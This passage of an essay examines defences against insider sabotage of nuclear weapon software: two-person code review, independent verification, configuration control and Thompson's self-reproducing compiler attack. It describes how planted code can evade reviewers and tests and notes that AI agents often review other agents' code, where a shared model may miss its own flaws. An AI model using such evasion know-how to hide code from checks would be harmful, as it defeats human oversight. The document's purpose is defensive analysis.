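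The 0.0012% in the table is the least realistic figure, because it assumes that two people turn malicious independently. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. They kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. Neither manager was dishonest, so multiplying the probabilities of dishonesty would not have predicted the theft. An intelligence service could likewise target both of the developers it needed.

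Conspiracy is not rare in general, either. Insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Yet in a survey they describe, most nuclear security experts thought a single malicious insider highly credible, and none thought the same of several acting together. The 10% cannot replace the invented 1%, because it is a share of crimes carried out, while the 1% is the chance that one approach to one colleague succeeds. Refused approaches would not appear in such a database. A nuclear programme facing a capable foreign service might well assume a higher chance than 1%, but an approach would still have to succeed one time in five to match the careless reviewer.

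### How carefully people read code

Little is public about how reviewers of nuclear software work, so there is no real figure to replace the 20%. The nearest recent evidence comes from open-source projects, and much of it concerns code written by AI agents. Most of these projects use GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A proposed change on GitHub, called a pull request, waits until someone accepts or rejects it.

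*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Of the roughly 13,000 that received a recorded review, about 59% were reviewed only by other AI agents, about 10% only by people, and about 31% by both. People wrote 28% of the comments, but more than a quarter of those gave the agent instructions instead of judging its code. In about 18% of all comments, a person directly assessed the code. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting, so these figures may understate human attention by an unknown amount.

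Separation of duties is hard to apply when one AI agent writes a change and another reviews it. If both run on the same model, whatever leads one to write a flaw may lead the other to miss it. The person who accepts the change may be the only human involved.

The volume of AI-written code adds to the pressure on reviewers. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release. The paper also cites research in which people judged code by whether it was readable, seemed plausible, or passed its tests. A competent saboteur's change would meet all three criteria.

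Guards who get too many false alarms can stop responding to them. A new detection system at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. In 2012 three protesters crossed four fences there and set off several detectors, but nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of harmless changes may likewise stop checking new ones carefully.

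Some of the evidence on reviewers' attention is weaker than it looks because it relies on their tone, and a reviewer can be both polite and thorough. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agent-written changes contained nearly twice as much redundant code as human-written ones, yet reviewers responded to them in a more neutral or positive tone. The paper suggests that reviewers may have been less careful because the code looked right and worked.

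Other results suggest the opposite. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. Reviewers could have been more careful, but the code could also have had more faults, or the agents could have misunderstood the comments. The paper also cites a study of 19,450 comments on agent-written changes, in which reviewers often raised security as well as documentation and style, so at least the people who comment are reading the changes.

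Many open-source projects now allow AI help if contributors disclose it and a person takes responsibility. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that projects with such policies also have more extensive review discussions, although this may be because projects that already cared about review are the ones that adopt policies. It also notes that earlier studies give little insight into how individual reviewers decide what to trust. Those studies mostly observe ordinary work, in which nearly all the changes were presumably honest, so they are evidence of how much attention reviewers pay but only indirect evidence of whether reviewers would notice sabotage. Reviewers in a nuclear programme probably do better because they have fewer changes to review and stricter rules, but nobody outside the programme can say by how much.

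### Whether more checkers help

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan's 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, argues that adding security forces can increase the risks it is meant to reduce. His argument is also a reason for caution about adding a second reviewer to make up for a careless one.

He gave three reasons. The first is the common-mode error, a single fault that disables every part at once. Adding engines to an aircraft makes a total loss of thrust less likely, but it also makes it more likely that an engine will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each added guard could be working for the attackers. The second is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to act. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected.

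Bunn (2004), replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts the warning but questions its strength, pointing out that Sagan's curves rest on assumed numbers because no public data show how strong the effects are. In Sagan's shirking model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each of *n* guards succeeds independently with probability *e*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Two guards at 60% each give 84%, three at 45% give slightly less, and six give zero. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each extra guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. The chance that at least one succeeds then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards.

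Bunn also noted that Russia's nuclear weapon guards use a three-man rule, and that a small force may not have enough people to run even a two-person rule. A traitor among five guards is a disaster if three attackers arrive, but a traitor among 20 makes much less difference.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a later computer simulation, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made security fall as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. These results depend on the model's assumptions that the organisation's ability to supervise stays constant and that the chance of infiltration rises as the force outgrows it. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it can't show that real guard forces behave this way.

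Sagan's first reason is weaker for code reviewers than for guards. Each new guard gets access to what he protects and could misuse it. A new reviewer who can only read and reject changes does not add that risk, provided every reviewer must approve each change. If reviewers can also edit the code, as testers could in some of the CERT cases, each one is another person who could plant malicious code.

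Shirking and shared failures can still weaken the two-person rule. In the invented team, two reviewers who each skip 20% of changes independently would both skip 4%, and the risk would fall from 0.1% to 0.02%. Shirking would cancel this gain only if each began to skip about 45%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.2. Shared causes are harder to avoid. If half of the skipping happens before deadlines, when nobody reads anything, the second reviewer doesn't help with those changes, and the risk falls only to about 0.056%.

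Bunn's answer to the lack of data was to use the mock attacks that nuclear sites already run and measure how guard forces of different sizes perform. A software programme could do something similar by slipping harmless but plainly wrong changes into the review queue and counting how many are approved. The people running the test would have to be independent of the team. Until 2003 the guards at Y-12 were rated "outstanding" in their exercises, and the ratings helped earn $2.2 million in bonuses. Investigators later learned that the contractor's managers had been telling the guards, up to three weeks ahead, which buildings the mock attackers would target.

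## Independent verification that looks for sabotage

A colleague who reviews a change usually has the same manager and deadline as its author, and the author may know how carefully the colleague reads. The US Air Force therefore adds a check by people outside the development organisation. For the software closest to the weapon, this is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), in which the checkers allow for the possibility that a developer is malicious. Two lighter checks are the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), which checks whether software meets the nuclear safety rules, and Nuclear Safety Regression Testing, which repeats selected tests after a change.

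### Which software gets which check

| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Confirm that the software does what it should and nothing else, and look for sabotage | Confirm that the software does what the rules require | Confirm that an update has not disturbed critical signals |
| Typical software | Starts, alters or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that does | Passes on targeting data, relays critical signals, or tests weapon components | Has changed, but does not itself affect critical signals |
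| Who does it | Independent verification organisation | Independent verification organisation | Usually the development organisation |
| Source of the tests | Verifiers write their own | Verifiers may use the developer's | The developer's existing tests |
| Protection of the check | Special measures against sabotage, and records that nobody can forge | Normal industry security | Normal industry security |

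The certifying office's guidelines call for an NSCCA on software that shares memory with nuclear-critical code, because a program can sometimes overwrite another program's data. This might let someone who writes a harmless display routine reach the prearm signal. The guidelines also call for an NSCCA on software that protects a weapon without human involvement. If a programme moves checked software to a different processor or rebuilds it with different tools, the verifiers do another NSCCA focused on the effects of the change.

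This sorting matters because reviewers assume good faith when they check any other component, even if a saboteur worked on it. Test equipment that could wrongly pass a faulty safing component, for example, gets only an NSATE. Regression testing involves even more trust, since the developer usually runs its own tests on its own update. The certifying office must first decide that the update is unlikely to affect nuclear functions, and it bases that decision partly on the programme office's analysis.

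### From objectives to tests

An NSCCA runs alongside development instead of waiting for a finished product. In outline, it works like this:

1. The programme office traces every critical signal from the operator's action to the weapon. It lists each component on the way and what that component could do to the signal.
2. The verification organisation turns the certification requirements into nuclear safety objectives, which are broad statements of what the software must and must not do.
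3. It breaks the objectives down into nuclear safety requirements, which are the most detailed statements that it will check.
4. It designs tests, analyses and tools from those requirements, including some that "actively seek out sabotage or unintended actions".
5. The certifying office approves the plan before the verifiers carry it out, although they can submit it in portions.
6. The verifiers examine the source code of the version that the programme expects to field. They can use design documents, but not as their only evidence.
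7. They run the software on hardware equivalent to the production model, rebuild it to confirm that it matches what the developer delivered, and send their report directly to the certifying office.

An objective might be that the software sends a prearm signal only after the crew has consented. Two detailed requirements could be that the routine that sends the signal reads the consent switch every time, and that no other routine can send it. A verifier can check the first requirement by operating the switch and watching the output, but checking the second requires searching the code for every place that could produce the signal.

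At steps 2 and 3, the verifiers must also show that every statement at one level corresponds to something at the next, in both directions. This catches written requirements that nobody planned to check, but not requirements that were never written down.

A 1990s report by NIST, the US standards institute, describes how verifiers decided where to spend their time. They divided the software into its smallest functions and rated each function's influence on each objective as high, medium or low. In the report's example, a function with one medium and two high ratings is evaluated with two techniques, and the other three functions with one each. The verifiers did no further analysis of functions that had no effect on a critical event.

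That is a sensible way to look for mistakes, but it is risky when looking for sabotage. The ratings depend on what a function appears to do, and someone who plants a function wants the analyst to misjudge it. The current rule on shared memory partly corrects this, because it selects code by what the code could reach. Verifiers doing an NSCCA on modified software must also analyse every component that interfaces with it, however small the modification.

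### "And nothing else"

The US Air Force requires the NSCCA team to verify that the system performs only authorised functions, only when authorised to, "and nothing else". Verifiers can test an authorised function by running it, but they have to establish "nothing else" mainly by reasoning about the code, because it must hold for every input, including those nobody tries.

One way to do this is to work backwards from the harm. In software fault tree analysis, which NIST describes in the same report, the analyst assumes that something dangerous has happened, such as a prearm signal without consent, and asks what must have been true just before. He joins the conditions with "and" if they all had to hold, or with "or" if any one was enough. He repeats the question for each condition until he reaches events that need no further explanation. If one of these is a condition that no requirement mentions,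 he may have found a planted function. He does not have to guess the hidden condition, because he started from its effect.

According to NIST, this method revealed a critical failure that testing had missed in the flight software of a University of California spacecraft. Engineers also applied the method to the 6,000 lines of code in a nuclear power plant's shutdown system and found it useful and easy to learn. But the trees can become very large, and the result depends on the analyst's skill. The method also works only for harms that somebody has thought of. An analyst who starts from "prearm without consent" needs a second tree to learn whether the software could fail to send a safing command.

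The Air Force considers analysis and inspection generally suitable for showing that software meets the design rules, but says that methods that run the software are more likely to detect anomalous behaviour, especially in complex systems. This is reasonable for honest errors but poor advice for finding sabotage, because a saboteur can write a function that waits for a condition chosen to keep it from appearing in tests.

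### Unused code

The Air Force also bans unused code from nuclear software, meaning code that the system never needs to run, such as a debugging routine that a programmer forgot to remove. The ban eliminates an obvious place to hide a planted function and spares verifiers from judging whether each unused piece is harmless.

Verifiers can look for unused code by measuring statement coverage, the share of statements that run during the tests. In a program that pays bills, for example, two clerks are supposed to sign each one:

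```
1  approved = no
2  if clerk A and clerk B have both signed:
3      approved = yes
4  if the bill number is 70417:
5      approved = yes
6  if approved = yes, pay the bill
```

A tester tries one bill with both signatures and another with only one. Statement 5 never runs, so coverage is five out of six, or 83%, and a tester who checks the missed statement will find the fraud. But if the programmer had instead written a single condition that approves a bill if both clerks have signed or if its number is 70417, the same two tests would run every statement, and coverage would be 100%.

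Aviation authorities expect developers of the most critical flight software to meet a stricter measure by showing that each part of a condition can change the outcome by itself. To meet it here, the tester would have to try bill 70417 and would presumably ask what was special about it. Even this measure would miss a calculation that goes wrong for a single value.

### Independence in management, money and technique

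For both NSCCA and NSATE, the US Air Force requires the verification organisation to be independent of the developer in management, money and technique.

The two organisations cannot belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, they cannot share a manager ranked below the commander of a major command (one of the Air Force's largest divisions) or the director of an agency. These rules address a weakness of review by colleagues, who may report to the same manager.

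Financial independence should mean that the developer can't reward a lenient verifier or cut the budget of a strict one. It doesn't make verifiers independent of the programme office, which chooses them. That office should give the certifying office a review of the verifiers' work at least once a year.

To be technically independent, the verifiers get their compilers and other tools from the original suppliers rather than from the developer, though these should be the same tools the developer uses. This protects them if someone has tampered with the developer's copy, but not if the supplier's own version contains something malicious. The verifiers may share a laboratory with the developer, but not at the same time, and for an NSCCA the government must approve the plan for overseeing this.

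The Air Force also bars a developer from taking on anyone from the verification organisation for three years after that person last worked there, or for the time between the last two official software releases if that is longer. A contractor may still employ the person on a different programme. Everyone in the verification organisation signs a non-disclosure agreement about its requirements, procedures and methods.

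The waiting period keeps knowledge of the tests from developers, so it applies only to people moving from verification to development. It does not stop a developer from joining the verifiers and checking code he helped write. The certifying office would have to prevent this when it decides whether the verifiers are independent.

### Keeping the tests secret

Verifiers are not allowed to share their methods, plans, configurations or other verification data with the developer. A saboteur who knows the tests can design around them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the verifiers' procedures would expose a planted function in 70% of the places where a developer could put it. A developer who knows nothing about the procedures has a 70% chance of being caught. If he knows exactly what they cover, he can choose one of the other places, and those procedures will not catch him.

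When verifiers find an error, they write a discrepancy report, and the developer must fix or mitigate any problem that affects safety. The report must not reveal which procedure found the error. This makes the repair harder, since a programmer normally wants to repeat the test that failed. The developer still learns that the verifiers were able to find that particular error.

Verifiers send ordinary discrepancy reports to the programme office and may also send them to the certifying office. If an error looks like sabotage, they must report it directly to the certifying office, so the people who run the programme, who might want to avoid a scandal or a delay, can't hold the report back. But sabotage can look exactly like carelessness. A verifier who sees a plausible mistake will probably file an ordinary report, and the developer will correct it without anyone asking who put it there.

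On the most natural reading of the rules, verifiers also cannot see the developer's procedures for finding sabotage until they have written their own. Otherwise they might repeat the developer's tests and miss the same problems.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

The value of a second organisation depends on whether it catches what the first one missed. The best-known evidence on this is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, which tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities worked alone to write programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

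Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 inputs should have caused two or more to fail. Instead 1,255 did, about ten times as many, and on a few inputs as many as eight programs failed together.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen programmer gets a particular input wrong, the chance that two programmers both get it wrong, averaged over all inputs, is

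E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value expected if failures were unrelated. The second is the variance of θ, which is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others.

The same formula applies to two people looking for planted functions. Suppose that half of all planted functions are easy to find and each checker misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard to find and each checker misses 50%. Each checker then misses 30% overall. If the two checkers' failures were unrelated, 9% of planted functions would get past both, but the true figure is 13%. A saboteur who can tell which kind is hard to find will use only that kind, and 25% will then get past both.

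Critics of the 1986 experiment objected that its programmers were students and that professional methods would have removed many of the shared faults. The comparison with verification is also loose, because verifiers read the existing software instead of writing a second version. In an NSCCA, they look for things that a colleague reviewing a change may never consider. This difference in purpose could do more to keep their mistakes separate from the developers' than working for another company does.

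### How often people find planted code

There is no public statistic on how often an NSCCA finds a planted function, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures this for weapon software. Experiments on ordinary software are only a rough guide.

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. An NSCCA team has more time, better tools and a smaller piece of software, which should help, but its task is harder if someone has deliberately disguised the code.

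In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried something closer to sabotage. Using false names, they sent the maintainers of Linux a few small changes that looked like repairs but would have introduced vulnerabilities. They argued that such changes could get through review, but the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later reported that the maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid change. The test was too small to give a reliable detection rate. The maintainers had not agreed to take part, and Linux developers responded by refusing contributions from the university.

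In the 1970s demonstrations, a manufacturer failed to find some planted functions even though it knew about them, which suggests that detection rates are low. But large operating systems of that period had far more code than a component an NSCCA team examines today, and the verifiers had weaker tools.

The Air Force could test verifiers as a programme might test its code reviewers, by planting harmless functions and counting how many they find. If a team found 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. To be equally sure that the team misses fewer than 1%, the Air Force would need a perfect score on about 300. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of function that the testers had thought of.

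### How the checks developed

The *Software Validation Study* (Brosius, 1973) shows what checking was like before these rules. Autonetics, the company that wrote the onboard software for the Minuteman III missile, examined its own development process for the Air Force. Brosius, an engineer there, interviewed colleagues and collected their files, often relying on their memories because documents were missing. He looked at about 40 problems and changes and traced 13 in detail. He concluded that the specific testing of the programs was "relatively unstructured, undisciplined" and only marginally adequate for the needs of the time. The company relied heavily on tests of the whole system.

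The study's stated concerns were cost, development time and quality, not sabotage. The programmers worked in machine language, with too little computer memory to divide the software cleanly into separate parts. This would have made the code hard for an outsider to follow, and sabotage somewhat easier to hide.

By 1987 the Air Force had a regulation on certifying nuclear weapon software, AFR 122-4 (dated 24 August), which NIST cites as the reference for NSCCA. The general design rules were in AFR 122-10, whose last edition is dated 14 May 1990. The Air Force later split AFR 122-10 into *AFI 91-107*, which requires units to comply with the design rules, and *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994), which contains them. In the 1994 text, software with control over a critical function "may undergo" an NSCCA. Under the current guidelines, verifiers "should" perform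 one on any component that meets the criteria, which is stronger but still leaves the final decision to the certifying office.

It is harder to say when the checkers began to consider malicious developers. According to NIST, the NSCCA had a technical part, which tested the software against safety requirements, and a procedural part, which protected against sabotage and collusion. The procedural part consisted of background investigations, clearances, document control, restricted access to test facilities and configuration management. The process therefore addressed sabotage by the 1990s, and probably by the late 1980s, since the reference for it is from 1987. But these measures covered people, documents and test equipment, and did not require anyone to look for sabotage in the developer's code.

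The 1994 criteria already required analysts to study each ground-launched missile system as a whole and identify ways an attacker could launch it without authority by defeating its safeguards. Yet a later definition of NSCCA, in the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A*, refers only to "unintended functions" and does not mention malice. That standard must date from 2006 or later, because it refers to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which was founded that year. Of these texts, the 2020 manual is the first that instructs verifiers to look for sabotage in the software itself, though the 2012 edition it replaced may have done so too.

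### The Navy, the weapon laboratories and Britain

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Certification* (1996), a chapter of a department-wide manual, required every US military service to arrange independent analyses before certifying a nuclear weapon system. Equipment counted as safe only if, among other things, it did not help to provide unauthorised signals to the weapon. Another chapter, *Safety Studies and Reviews* (1996), set up temporary groups to study each system. Their members could not be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing it. The groups reviewed whatever analyses of unauthorised launch and related software were available, and the chair had to record minority opinions.

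These rules covered the Navy's missile submarines, so their weapon systems needed independent analysis. The department did not explicitly require a search of the code for sabotage, and the Navy does not appear to have published an equivalent of the NSCCA rules. Its public work on software safety includes the *Software System Safety Handbook* (Alberico, Bozarth and colleagues, 1999), a general guide produced with the Army and the Air Force.

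Little is public about how the Department of Energy's weapon laboratories check their software for sabotage, but some older evidence exists about the department's general standards. In *Quality Assurance for Safety-Related Software at Department of Energy Defense Nuclear Facilities* (2000), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, found deficiencies in the department's software quality assurance. It reported that little had improved because no senior leader had "actively accepted responsibility" for the work. The report is more than 25 years old and covers software that keeps nuclear facilities safe, so it is weak evidence about the code inside warheads today.

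Britain has a public standard for civil reactor software but no comparable one for weapons. The British nuclear regulator belongs to the international Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, which published *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the latest revision of a text from 2000. British submarines carry American-made Trident missiles, so the US Navy's checks presumably also matter for Britain. Public documents do not show who checks the British parts of the system, or whether those checkers look for sabotage.

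### Cost and a small pool of experts

An NSCCA is expensive because a second organisation has to acquire its own tools, write its own tests and analyse every component that interfaces with a modified one. This gives programmes a reason to put off changes, and an old fault may stay in the software because fixing it would require another check. The US Air Force tells programme offices to design their systems so that components that affect critical signals need as few updates as possible.

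The main reply is that designers control much of the cost. If they keep the nuclear-critical code small and give it its own memory, most updates to the rest of the system need only a lighter check. Verifiers can also report in stages instead of only at the end. A stronger objection is that the money might be better spent on designs that leave a saboteur with less to attack. NSCCA has no public detection rate, so nobody outside the programme can show that this is wrong.

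Another objection is that isolation makes the checkers worse at their job. Brosius concluded that communication between specialists was the key to getting Minuteman III's requirements right, and much of what he needed to know was in engineers' heads. Verifiers who work apart from the developers may miss things they would have learned in a short conversation. But the secrecy rules mainly restrict what verifiers tell developers. The programme office must give the verifiers all the data they need to reach a conclusion, and if the data they get is not enough, the software should not pass.

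The shortage of experts is harder to answer. Verifiers need to understand nuclear weapon systems, small embedded computers and methods of sabotage, and they need security clearances. The waiting period makes the shortage a little worse, although it keeps people out of only one programme's development team. Some of the few qualified people probably have the same training and former employers, so they may overlook the same things even if they now work for different companies. A programme could reduce this risk by adding a few verifiers from outside the weapons industry, such as people who analyse malicious software for banks. These recruits would take time to clear and train, and would at first be slower to notice when a prearm routine looked wrong.

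## Configuration control from source code to fielded software

The verifiers' findings apply only to the exact version of the software they examined. They don't cover what the weapon runs if a maintainer loads last year's version by mistake or a saboteur swaps the file. Configuration control prevents both by requiring every change to be recorded and approved, so that the weapon runs the version the verifiers checked.

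A saboteur can make the swap by changing the source code after the review, altering the compiler's output, tampering with the disc on its way to the base, or overwriting the weapon system's memory. The US Air Force has a rule for each of these.

### One release, from repository to weapon

The US Air Force requires the developer to keep source code, finished software and verification tools in a "secure, non-repudiable" configuration management system. Non-repudiable means that a programmer who fixes a timing fault in the routine that reads the prearm consent switch, for example, can't credibly deny making the change later. A username and password are not enough, as shown by the programmer who submitted code from his boss's account.

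Programmers usually sign their changes digitally. Each programmer has a secret number called a private key, often stored on a smart card, which combines the key with a short fingerprint of the change to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce it. The signature identifies the card that signed the change but does not prove who made it, since someone could borrow the card or plant malicious software that gives it a different file to sign.

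The manual is inconsistent about whether developers of software that gets the lighter NSATE check need a non-repudiable configuration management system. Its summary table lists only industry-standard configuration management for this software, but its general requirements call for a non-repudiable system. The verifiers in an NSCCA need their own non-repudiable system, which they audit to show that they tracked the versions they verified and used only tools they had reviewed.

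Next, the verifiers compile the source code they have read and compare the result bit for bit with the object code that the developer delivered. If every bit matches, the delivered object code is what this compiler produces from that source code. Someone has to explain any difference.

The comparison works only if the same source code always compiles to the same object code, and many compilers don't guarantee that. Some insert the time of compilation into the object code. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, cites a report that one Java compiler's output depended on where data sat in the computer's memory. Proving that such differences are harmless is extremely difficult if an adversary may have created some of them. The US Air Force therefore tells developers to design software that compiles reproducibly. It also rejects just-in-time compilation,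 which translates code while the program runs and can give a different result each time.

The manual says verifiers "should" rebuild the software, but it requires programmes to field only the certified configuration and mentions bit-for-bit comparison as one way to meet that requirement. The rebuild shows that the certified object code came from the source code, while the comparison before fielding shows that the object code on the aircraft is the certified object code. As the manual is worded, a programme could therefore meet the requirement without anyone having rebuilt the software from source.

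When software travels by radio, or on media outside the weapon system's immediate control, the US Air Force requires encryption, digital signatures or something similar. The certifying office prefers encryption, which is a little odd, because encryption mainly hides the software, whereas a signature reveals tampering. With some kinds of encryption, an attacker can flip bits in the program by flipping bits in the encrypted file. Other kinds detect this, and under the manual the National Security Agency approves the method. If a programme doesn't protect the software properly, any system that could modify it in transit may need an NSCCA.

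Crews can also carry the software on discs or flash drives. Rewritable media need protection that reveals tampering. For write-once discs, the developer must use a fresh disc, record everything in a single session, and close the disc so that nobody can add to it. The developer then compares the disc with the original, bit for bit, using a different program from the one that wrote it. Otherwise, a tampered disc-writing program could write an altered copy and report a perfect match.

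Finally, the weapon system loads the software. The US Air Force requires secure boot, which starts from a root of trust. This is a small piece of code or a key that is very hard to change, usually because it is built into the hardware. That code checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each program can then check the next. The system must treat a load as failed until it gets positive confirmation, and must report the result to the crew. If it detects an unauthorised change to the code while running, it must stop all critical signals and return to a safe state.

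Secure boot depends on the key that signs approved software. Anyone who can use that key can make the weapon system accept any program. The manual does not specify who should hold it, but separation of duties would suggest keeping it away from the development organisation and requiring two people to use it.

### Thompson's compiler

All these steps assume that the compiler translates honestly. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, attacked that assumption in his 1984 lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. His argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) runs as follows:

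1. Computers run object code, and compilers produce that object code from source code.
2. Someone can alter a compiler so that it adds hidden instructions when it translates one particular program.
3. A compiler is also a program. People often write it in the language it translates, so each new version passes through an older one.
4. The alteration can therefore have another part, which puts the whole alteration into any new version of the compiler.
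5. Once the altered compiler is in use, the saboteur can delete every trace from the compiler's source code, and later versions will still contain the alteration.

Someone could therefore read all the source code of a program and its compiler, recompile both, and still run the hidden instructions. Thompson's altered compiler changed the Unix login program to accept an extra password. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code.

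Thompson gave a harmless example of the fifth premise. Programmers in the language C write \v for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add this symbol to a C compiler, a programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The new compiler translates \v as 11, so the programmer can then replace the 11 in the source code with \v. From then on, the source code defines \v as \v, and the number 11 remains only in the object code. A hidden instruction can remain there in the same way after someone deletes it from the source code.

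Thompson said he had read of the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics but could no longer find the reference. The critique was a report by Karger and Schell, who had pointed out that the Multics compiler was written in its own language, so a trap door in it could maintain itself.

The fourth premise is the most fragile, because the altered compiler has to recognise its own source code even after programmers have rewritten parts of it. If it fails to do so once, the next version is clean. Wheeler replies that a saboteur can make the compiler look for several patterns, so one failure doesn't matter. If the alteration misfires, programmers will probably take it for an ordinary compiler fault and work around it.

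The conclusion also covers only people who read source code. Someone who reads the object code could find the hidden instructions. That is impractical for a large compiler but may be feasible for a small component on the path of a prearm signal. The US Air Force tells verifiers to disassemble object code (turn it back into readable instructions) "as necessary". But according to Wheeler, Thompson also altered the disassembler to hide his change. Verifiers who rely on a disassembler should get it from a different supplier than the compiler.

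The rebuild is vulnerable to the kind of compiler sabotage Thompson described. The verifiers have to use the same compiler as the developer, since otherwise the bits would not match. If a saboteur at the supplier altered that compiler, both organisations would produce the same sabotaged object code, and the comparison would find no difference.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which he credits to a 1998 posting by Henry Spencer. It needs the suspect compiler, its source code, and a check compiler from a different origin.

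1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the suspect compiler itself. If the output differs from the suspect compiler, the build is not reproducible, and someone has to fix that first. A match says nothing about sabotage, because an altered compiler reproduces itself too.
2. Compile the same source code with the check compiler. This gives an intermediate compiler. Its bits will differ from those of the suspect compiler, but it should behave the same way.
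3. Compile the same source code again with the intermediate compiler.
4. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If c(*s*, *X*) is the output when compiler *X* translates source code *s*, *A* is the suspect compiler and *T* is the check compiler, the test is whether

c(*s*, c(*s*, *T*)) = *A*.

The suspect compiler never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it can't interfere with them. The intermediate compiler does what the source code describes. If the suspect compiler does too, both must produce the same output from the same input. If the bits differ, either the suspect compiler contains something that is not in its source code or one of the method's assumptions is false.

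Wheeler lists four assumptions:

- The check compiler, the comparison program and the computers they run on do not contain the same hidden alteration as the suspect compiler, and the tester has genuine copies of the suspect compiler and its source code.
- The check compiler interprets the source code in the way its authors intended.
- All settings that affect the output are the same.
- The suspect compiler's source code describes a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input.

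The check compiler may be slow, and may even be sabotaged itself, as long as that sabotage does not affect this test. To defeat the test, a saboteur would have to alter both compilers so that they insert the same thing. Using a check compiler much older than the suspect one makes this harder, since hardly anyone could plant an alteration aimed at a compiler not yet written. This works only if the old copy is genuine, so Wheeler recommends protected original media over a download.

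He tried the method on a small C compiler called tcc, with the widely used GCC as the check compiler. The test ran into problems with how the compilers handled certain kinds of number, which shows that small, unintentional faults can interfere with the method. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) adds a formal proof and tests on a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted copy of it, and GCC. Several attempts on GCC failed before one worked, so the method is practical for a large compiler but not quick.

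A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If a saboteur has put the hidden instructions in the source code, the compiler will still match it. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which the saboteur adds self-perpetuating code to one version of the source and removes it from the next. A tester who examines only the first and last versions will miss the attack, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test on every release.

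Diverse double-compiling shows that Thompson's attack can be detected if a second compiler exists. It does not remove the wider risk he warned of, that someone could hide the same kind of attack in a loader or in a processor's microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside the chip. Wheeler suggests extending the test to all the software on a machine, which is possible in principle but requires rebuilding the whole operating system.

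Programmers have also tried to avoid starting from a large compiler. In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which distributes free software, built its compilers from source code in stages, beginning with a 357-byte program. A person can check that program by hand, but the build still needed an existing operating system kernel and a much larger helper program.

### Buying compilers without saying why

The US Air Force does not certify compilers, but it expects them to be mature and to come from a reputable source. The certifying office may reject particular tools or vendors because of what it knows about threats. The Air Force also requires developers to buy compilers through "blind buys", or in some other way that stops the tool's maker or a hostile party from recognising that the tool is for a nuclear weapon system.

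The idea is that a saboteur who doesn't know which copy the weapon programme will use has to alter many copies, and each altered copy adds to the chance of discovery. As an invented example, suppose a supplier sells 5,000 copies and each altered copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered. Altering 50 copies gives the saboteur a 1% chance of reaching the weapon programme and a 5% chance of discovery. Altering all 5,000 guarantees that he reaches it, but raises the chance of discovery to over 99%.

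The protection is weaker than these figures suggest. An alteration like Thompson's looks for a particular program rather than a particular customer, so a saboteur could alter every copy of the compiler without causing harm in other programs. Such copies would be much harder to detect. The saboteur would have to know roughly what the weapon's source code looks like, so stealing code can help with later sabotage. Some compilers for unusual processors have very few customers, and a supplier might guess who they are. A developer can also reveal its identity by sending the supplier a piece of code with a fault report.

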